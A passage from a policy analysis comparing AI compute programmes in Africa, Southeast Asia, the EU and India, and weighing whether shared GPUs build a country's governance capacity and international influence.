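Gitau's estimate that the whole continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year is surprisingly low. Cassava's planned 3,000 GPUs could supply about ten times that. Her estimate probably covers only researchers, start-ups and public bodies with specific projects, and the 5% may be the time they can afford. If so, the immediate shortage is mainly of money, and it would be fairly cheap to fix. At $3 an hour, all 2.5 million hours would cost $7.5 million a year. Gitau also described negotiations with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) for 1.5 million hours.

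In some countries, money alone would not be enough. Nigeria has the highest demand for compute in Gitau's ranking, but its power supply and institutions make it less ready for investment. In the same session Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest organisation Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that stand idle because a country lacks suitable data, models or skills. The Indian scheme, the session's main example of success, already has some of that problem.

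Other African projects are too new to have results. Whitehead (2026) reported in *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* on 5 October 2026 that UNDP and GSMA, which represents mobile operators, had signed a partnership whose stated priority is access to compute. Mobile operators already bill millions of African customers, so they could help sell small amounts of computing time to local firms.

In July 2026, Google announced that it would launch an AI lab in Ghana with partners and build a hub in South Africa's Eastern Cape for undersea cables to Australia and India (Tanner, *Google Cloud launches new AI development initiatives for Africa*). The hub may help regulators more than the lab, because extra cable routes make it less likely that one accident will disconnect a country, as happened in West Africa in 2024.

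The Centre for High Performance Computing in Cape Town, which South Africa shares with its neighbours, is already running. It mainly serves scientists, but it could probably spare a few machines for a regional testing team. The South African Institute of International Affairs wants the BRICS countries' New Development Bank to finance more shared compute.

Kenya's government has so far done more than any other in Africa to test AI models, although the country had no AI chips in either cloud census. South Africa has the chips, but its draft AI policy failed because of invented references. A joint project could combine Kenya's testing experience with South Africa's computing power. It could also recruit the African developers of InkubaLM, a language model for isiZulu, isiXhosa and other African languages, who are well placed to test other models in those languages.

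### Southeast Asia's data centre boom

Private companies have paid for most of Southeast Asia's AI computing capacity and sell it to whoever can afford it. In 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand, Microsoft committed $2.2 billion to Malaysia, and Huawei and Alibaba made comparable investments, according to *Beyond the Matrix*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of this capacity is now in service. Thakur reports in *The Architecture of Inclusion* that Google opened a cloud region in Bangkok in January 2026. Other projects are at an earlier stage, such as the data centre for AI work that the American company Equinix announced for Kuala Lumpur in May.

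Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba, so it has an alternative if the United States or China threatens to cut it off. But Tech Policy Press explains that hosting both may expose its citizens' data to American and Chinese law. The strategy did little to protect Malaysia from the American chip licences of November 2026.

The region also has a small public machine. In June 2026 ASEAN opened a computing facility in Indonesia that it shares with South Korea. It cost $16 million, about 0.5% of what Google and Microsoft committed in 2024, and it serves start-ups, universities and public agencies that can't afford their own. Its speed is 4.2 petaflops, or 4,200 trillion operations a second. Supercomputer ratings normally refer to 64-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 manages roughly 34 to 67 trillion operations a second, depending on the method. The facility is therefore equivalent to between

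4,200 ÷ 67 ≈ 63 and 4,200 ÷ 34 ≈ 124

H100s. That is far too small to train a frontier model, but it could run several language tests at once.

India has many more idle machines than that and might share them. At the New Delhi summit, a working group that India chaired with Kenya and Egypt proposed Maitri, a voluntary platform for sharing compute, data and models between countries. Shaun Seow, who heads a network of Asian philanthropists, raised two objections. The more serious is that many countries require companies to process data within their borders. He also said that a delay of 50 to 100 milliseconds makes it impractical for India and Indonesia to share machines, but that delay matters little for most purposes and not at all for a test that runs overnight.

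Rules have developed more slowly than data centres. ASEAN extended its 2024 AI guide to generative AI in January 2025, but the guide is voluntary. According to CSIS, ASEAN governments have only begun to consider common rules for data centres.

This gap has already had consequences. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data into Malaysia and used restricted American chips there to train AI models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought a host government could audit this kind of work before it began. There is no sign that Malaysia did so. Instead, the United States considered tighter chip controls and later imposed them.

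Malaysia is now trying to catch up, and its National AI Office began public consultations on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026. Malaysia's large data centre industry will give it some authority over how companies develop AI if the bill lets inspectors examine what runs in the centres. If the bill covers only AI products sold in Malaysia, hosting the centres will not have given the country any extra authority.

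Common rules for the whole region will be harder. CSIS cites a ranking of governments' readiness for AI in which Singapore is second in the world, Laos 137th and Myanmar 143rd. It also finds that ASEAN has not participated meaningfully as a bloc in the Global Partnership on AI or the AI summits. But ASEAN's members can agree on detailed texts when trade is at stake. In May 2026 they finished negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which Thakur hopes will bring their rules on data and cybersecurity closer together.

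### Europe's gigafactories

The EU adopted a binding AI law before it began to plan for frontier-scale compute. In April 2025 the European Commission set out plans for two kinds of facility (Sieker 2025, *Built for Purpose?*). Nineteen "AI factories", each with up to 25,000 H100s or their equivalent, would serve researchers, start-ups and smaller companies. Five "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000, would train and run frontier models. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the gigafactories' capital costs, implying a total of about €60 billion, or €12 billion per site. Private investors and national governments would have to provide the rest.

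Europe already has large public machines, such as LUMI in Finland and Jupiter in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The gigafactories were still proposals when Sieker wrote that October. On paper, one of them could train a frontier model of that year. With 100,000 H100s at full speed, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 would take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 million seconds

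or about 58 days. Real training runs are less efficient and would take at least twice as long. The greater difficulty is that frontier models keep growing. According to Sieker, the operations needed for the best models have increased by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. If that continued for two years, a frontier run would need 4.4², or about 19, times as many operations, and the same site would take about three years to complete it.

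Sieker mainly objects that Europe may not have enough customers for the gigafactories. By October 2025 developers had trained 36 models with more than 10²⁵ operations. American companies made 28, Chinese companies six, and the French company Mistral two. Only leading AI developers generate work on the scale that the gigafactories are meant for, and Mistral is the only one based in Europe. Sieker therefore recommends offering many smaller customers technical support as well as computing power, and asking every bidder for projected workloads and commitments from users.

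India's experience strengthens this objection. Its GPUs are cheap by world standards, but companies still struggle to find users for them. The EU is planning for about 500,000 H100s in the gigafactories alone, roughly thirteen times as many GPUs as India's official total.

The EU could increase demand by awarding public contracts to European companies, one likely effect of the ownership tiers in the Cloud and AI Development Act. Tech Policy Press expects this to raise costs and somewhat reduce capability in the near term.

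In August 2026 the act was still a recent proposal, and it can become law only after the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. The AI Act took about three years from proposal to adoption. The tiers also would not address the supply of chips, so a fully European gigafactory would still depend on American export policy.

None of this would automatically help the EU's AI Office supervise developers. The Commission could reserve time in each gigafactory for the office's testers, as Marenia did in its data centre. That might be harder to arrange now than a few years ago because, as Sieker observes, the Commission shifted its attention in 2025 from regulating AI to competing in it.

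### Compute, governance capacity and international influence

The programmes differ most in what came with the machines.

| Programme | Money | Working machines | Users and price | Owner or operator | Governance alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion promised, 2.7% spent by December 2025 | 17,300 GPUs installed by June 2025, more since | Approved Indian projects, up to 40% subsidy | Private companies in India | Safety institute and eight research projects |
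| Cassava's facility | Private | In operation, number of GPUs uncertain | Commercial customers | Cassava, with Nvidia as a shareholder | Left to national regulators |
| Commercial data centres in Southeast Asia | Billions of dollars, private | Many, including Bangkok since January 2026 | Commercial customers | Mostly foreign companies | Voluntary ASEAN guide; Malaysian bill in consultation |
| ASEAN–Korea facility | $16 million | Equivalent to 63–124 H100s since June 2026 | Start-ups, universities and public agencies | ASEAN and South Korea | Voluntary ASEAN guide |
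| EU gigafactories | €20 billion in public money promised | None by October 2025 | Not yet settled | Public and private investors | AI Act and AI Office, from 2024 |

India is the clearest case of compute and governance capacity growing within one programme, though compute grew much faster. Both have also grown in the EU, but the law came first and didn't depend on compute. Malaysia and Thailand gained a lot of compute before they had binding AI rules. In Kenya, only governance capacity grew. Kenyan graders joined an international test, while the country's largest data centre project stalled.

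India provides the best evidence that such a programme can increase a country's influence. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the New Delhi summit put access to compute on the agenda and raised the question of who controls the basic resources for AI. A brief from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, ISAS (2026), credits India with bringing rich and developing countries together. *India's AI Ecosystem Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) reports that 13 companies joined voluntary commitments on frontier AI and that over 90 countries signed the declaration, though SAIIA puts the number of signatories at over 80. Speakers at the summit cited the Indian GPUs as proof that a developing country could build shared compute. India's proposals on access, such as Maitri, probably carried more weight because India already had a working scheme.

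But India was influential before it had the GPUs. It hosted the summit of the Global Partnership on AI in December 2023 and chaired the organisation in 2024 (MeitY, *IndiaAI Mission*, 2024). The deadline for companies to bid for the first shared GPUs was 28 November 2024. With 1.4 billion people and a large technology industry, India could very likely have hosted the 2026 summit without the GPUs.

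The other regions offer even less evidence that compute brings influence. The EU's AI Act was shaping foreign companies' plans before the Commission proposed any gigafactories, and Malaysia's data centres did not give it a say in the American chip rules. Most of these programmes are less than three years old, though, and influence could take longer to appear. A change in a model or an international text that resulted from tests on the new machines would be convincing evidence. India could try to produce such evidence soon. When the government buys five years of time on its next 10,000 GPUs, it could reserve some for the Safety Institute and pay for the testers to use it.
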